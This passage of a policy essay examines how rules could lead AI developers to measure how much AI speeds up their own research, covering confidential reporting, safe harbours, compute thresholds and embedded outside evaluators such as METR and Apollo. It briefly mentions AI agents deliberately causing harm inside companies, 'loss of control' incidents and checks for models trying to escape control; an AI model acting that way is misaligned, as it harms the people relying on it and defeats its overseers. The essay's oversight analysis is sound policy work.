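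A speedup figure would probably belong with the training information that only governments see. Access to competitors' safety information could still give a developer a reason to join. In the example, with no confidentiality, that information would have to be worth more than 20 to a developer with a 40% chance of a high speedup, and more than 70 to one with a 90% chance. But the developer most likely to have a high speedup is often the leader, which has the least to learn from the others.

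Companies could also pool their figures. METR piloted something similar for a different risk, that AI agents inside a company might deliberately cause harm. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) described a plan to assess companies one by one and combine the results into public assessments of the whole industry. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in the pilot and gave METR access to their most capable internal models. METR wrote a private report for each company and one public report. The companies could decide which non-public evidence the public report disclosed, but had no editorial control.

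Google and Meta publish little about how they automate research, so their participation in the pilot suggests that confidentiality can bring in secretive companies. However, the results imposed no duties, so the pilot doesn't show what those companies would do if a high figure required them to adopt costly safeguards.

Reporting only an industry average would remove the reason not to measure, but an average of four companies hides very little about each one. Suppose the average speedup is 1.5x and one company has already published 1.9x. The other three must then average about 1.37x, and if one of them knows its own figure is 1.2x, it can work out that the remaining two average 1.45x. For this reason, statistical agencies avoid publishing totals that cover only a few firms.

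When evidence is confidential, outsiders can't check it. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argued that the science of losing control of AI is too immature for people to rely on opaque judgements, because companies don't make standardised claims about risk that an auditor could verify. The same is true of speedup, because there is no accepted method for measuring it. If METR's evidence had stayed entirely private, other researchers couldn't have pointed out how much its estimate depends on assumptions about the difficulty of the benchmark tasks.

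Confidential supervision has failed in banking. American supervisors keep examiners inside the largest banks and treat what they find as confidential, partly so that banks will be frank with them. Silicon Valley Bank had 31 open warnings from supervisors when it failed in 2023, according to a Federal Reserve review, and its depositors had not seen them. The supervisors knew about many of the bank's problems but didn't make it solve them in time. Public reporting might have put more pressure on the bank and its supervisors, but it might also have caused the run on the bank earlier.

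### Protecting companies that measure in good faith

A safe harbour promises a company that a study it carried out honestly won't be used against it, or will be used only in limited ways. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) illustrates the fear behind such rules with *Grimshaw v. Ford*, a case over the Ford Pinto's fuel tank that Ford lost partly because of its own records. AI developers have new reasons to worry. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, California sued OpenAI in November 2026, and the state's attorney general said there had been 80 incidents involving a "loss of control".

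Suppose half of the 60 that a developer loses through publicity comes from lawsuits. A safe harbour against lawsuits alone would reduce the loss from a high figure from 100 to 70, and measuring would be worth 20 − 28 = −8. The developer would still not measure, so the safe harbour would have to be combined with another rule. Protecting the developer from every loss, including the loss from safeguards, would make measuring worth 20 again, but a high figure would then no longer lead to safeguards that protect people.

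Aviation has had a limited safe harbour since 1976. Pilots can report mistakes and near misses to NASA, which removes their names before sharing what it learns. If the aviation regulator later finds a violation by other means, it generally waives the penalty as long as the pilot reported it within ten days and didn't break the rule deliberately. The protection doesn't cover crimes or accidents. The environmental audit policy offers companies similar leniency for reporting violations.

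In these programmes the person who reports usually has little to gain by continuing the mistake, but a developer whose research is running three times faster because of AI gains from every month it continues without safeguards. If its managers learned of the speedup in March and did nothing until December, a victim of a later disaster would want to show the court the March study, and a safe harbour could prevent that. Casper and colleagues instead want laws that require developers to document risks, and want courts to be able to compare one developer's documents with another's. They think a company takes more care when it must write down what it knows and outsiders can read it.

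As a compromise, a safe harbour could protect the study for a limited period, such as 90 days, and lapse if the company hadn't added the required safeguards by then. The managers who did nothing from March to December would lose their protection in June. The period would have to be short because a developer working at twice its old pace makes six months' worth of progress in three.

Banking also has a narrower protection. Since 2006, an American bank has been able to give its supervisor a document covered by attorney-client privilege without losing the privilege against anyone else. A similar rule would let an AI developer show a regulator a privileged speedup study without having to hand it to plaintiffs. But it might encourage the company to have its lawyers commission every study to keep the results from others, as companies did after data breaches.

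### Duties that don't depend on the figure

Legislators could instead attach duties to something the developer can't avoid knowing, such as how much computing power it uses, how much it spends or how many people it employs. If every developer above a certain size must pay 40 for extra security, it pays 40 whether or not it measures its speedup. Measuring is then worth 20 at every probability, as it was with no rule.

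President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI worked this way. According to Kolt and colleagues, it initially applied to any model that took more than 10^26 computing operations to train, or 10^23 if the training data was mostly genetic sequences. Developers had to tell the government about their training activities and who possessed the finished model. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025. California also uses the 10^26 threshold to decide which companies its law covers, but not to decide what they must report about internal use.

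Computing power, however, is only loosely related to danger. A developer with an enormous stock of chips might get little help from AI in its research, while a smaller one might be doing research three times as fast because of AI. Casper and colleagues accept that computing power and cost can be poor proxies for risk, but they think this matters much more for substantive rules, which limit what developers can do with their AI, than for process rules, which govern how they do it. A badly targeted ban can do real damage, whereas a badly targeted requirement to register a model causes some unnecessary paperwork. They conclude that uncertainty about AI's risks can be a reason to postpone substantive rules, but is a reason to adopt process rules now.

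Applied to speedup, their argument supports requiring every large developer to keep records, give auditors access and perhaps maintain basic security. It gives much less support to making all of them slow down. To require a slowdown, a regulator would need to know which developers are moving fast, and developers would again have an incentive not to measure their speedup.

A trigger more closely tied to the research would be better targeted. A rule could require more safeguards when agents ran for more than, say, two workdays per human workday. The figure in OpenAI's research organisation in the summer was 3.1. A company needs figures like this to allocate its chips, so it would have a strong reason to keep collecting them. But it could reduce the agents' total running time without slowing its research, for example by using fewer agents that each do more, and legislators would have to keep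 changing the rule.

Developers might also expect legislators to use the information against them later. Casper and colleagues answer this "slippery slope" objection by saying that new rules would follow only if the evidence persuaded policymakers, which is what evidence is for. That is a good answer for the public, but it doesn't change the developer's calculation. Suppose there is a 30% chance that a future law will impose a loss of 100 on a developer with a high figure. For a developer with a 40% chance of a high speedup, measuring is worth 20 − 0.4 × 30 = 8, so it still measures. For a developer with a 90% chance, measuring is worth 20 − 0.9 × 30 = −7, so it doesn't measure.

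### Evaluators inside the company

Evaluators with access to a company's records could make ignorance less useful, as outside estimates do. If they recognised 80% of high speedups, the developer in the example would choose to measure whether the chance of a high speedup was 40% or 90%, though at 90% measuring would be only slightly better than not measuring.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), his September call for AI companies to slow down, Amodei proposed that each company give teams of outsiders permanent, employee-like access. According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, these teams would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents and help assess models during training. Anthropic promised to give this access whatever its rivals did. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, replied that employee-like access was a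 good idea and that OpenAI would adopt it too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*.

Anthropic moved first, giving METR longer-term access in October. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), it explained that it wants evaluators to see information too sensitive to publish, and to publish their conclusions. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, METR's team has office space, company computers and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. Under the terms, Anthropic can't veto the team's findings, and the team can publicly dispute Anthropic's redactions.

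Other evaluators get less access. Anthropic is creating three tiers, and evaluators in the lowest, such as the biosecurity nonprofit SecureBio, do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, Anthropic's first named evaluator was Accenture, a consulting firm that it pays and already runs a joint business group with. A group of evaluators had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess.

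The access Anthropic gives METR excludes legally privileged information, so METR might be unable to see a speedup study that Anthropic's lawyers had commissioned.

OpenAI announced its first agreements on November 16, with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. Apollo will look for signs that models try to escape control, METR will examine OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, Transluce will review OpenAI's tests of model behaviour, and Goodfire will analyse what happens inside models, mainly for the company's own researchers. None of the four has the task of estimating how much AI speeds up OpenAI's research.

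The terms also give OpenAI more control than Anthropic has over METR. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists the conditions of the six-week project, which Transluce says is not comparable to employee-level access. OpenAI approves Transluce's staff, decides whether to grant requests for more access and can ask for redactions. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the full report. Such a ban would severely weaken a speedup assessment, because METR's estimate for Anthropic depended heavily on unreleased models.

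Apollo's team of six will spend four months at OpenAI, according to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), which stresses Apollo's right to explain publicly what limited its work. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so. OpenAI can't ask for a redaction merely because a finding is unfavourable.

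Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Altman's promise. He also praised OpenAI for later publishing data on its models' perplexity over time. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, so the data could help outsiders judge how fast the models are improving.

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that only two of the assessors seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Those messages would be particularly useful for measuring speedup, since Anthropic used its own Slack messages to build its R&D Automation Index. OpenAI replied that no standards exist for embedded evaluations, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors, and that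 they can ask to speak to more employees.

Employees may also be reluctant to talk. In October OpenAI fired three people, saying they had broken its rules on handling sensitive information. Two of them believed they had lost their jobs because of how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputed, according to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026). Either way, a researcher who knows, for example, that the company's speedup is 3x now has more reason to hesitate before telling an evaluator.

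A company that hosts evaluators voluntarily can therefore refuse to let them study its speedup, for the same reasons it might choose not to measure the speedup itself. In the example, the evaluators' chance of recognising a high speedup would then fall from 80% to zero, and measuring would again lose the developer 20. An evaluator changes the developer's incentives only if a law, or a contract the company can't easily change, includes speedup in the evaluator's work. Anthropic's arrangement comes closest, because METR has wide access and the company can't veto METR's conclusions.

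### Combining the rules

Confidential reporting and a worst-case presumption work much better together than separately. With public reporting, the burden on developers without a figure has to be at least 80 to make every developer measure. If confidential reporting reduces the loss from a high figure to 40, a burden of 20 is enough, because even a developer that is certain of a high speedup loses only 20 by measuring. A regulator could then place a fairly light burden on a company that had tried to measure and failed.

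Activity thresholds also work well with a presumption. REACH uses both, with tonnage determining which companies must register a chemical, and companies barred from selling the chemical without data. For AI, computing power and revenue could determine which developers had to show that their speedup was low. No developer could then avoid the presumption by not measuring its speedup.

Giving evaluators the right to publish can conflict with confidential reporting. A developer that shares its speedup figure with a regulator in confidence may fear that an evaluator working in its offices will reveal it, and so give the evaluator less access. Reuters reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had both sought significant control over what outside reviewers could publish, because they worried about trade secrets. One way to reduce this conflict would be to let evaluators publish the overall speedup and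 their confidence in it, but have them send the evidence about its causes only to the regulator.

A safe harbour does little to encourage measurement when the law also sets a severe threshold. Suppose the law ordered a developer to stop training when its speedup reached 2x, which raised its loss from a high figure from 100 to 300. Protection from lawsuits would reduce this loss to 270, and measuring would be worth 20 − 108 = −88. To make the developer measure, the safe harbour would have to remove more than 250 of the 300, which would exempt the company from most of what the threshold was meant to impose.

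If a high figure cost 300, a worst-case presumption would still make every developer measure, but developers would gain much more from measuring badly. Compared with a full study, the weak test saves a developer 16 when a high figure costs 100 and 72 when it costs 300. The developer would therefore have more reason to argue for loose standards and to pick the method with the lowest estimate. Safeguards that grew with the speedup would weaken that incentive. If their cost rose evenly from 0 at 1x to 300 at 4x, reporting 1.9x instead of 2.1x would save a developer 20, compared with 300 under the single threshold.
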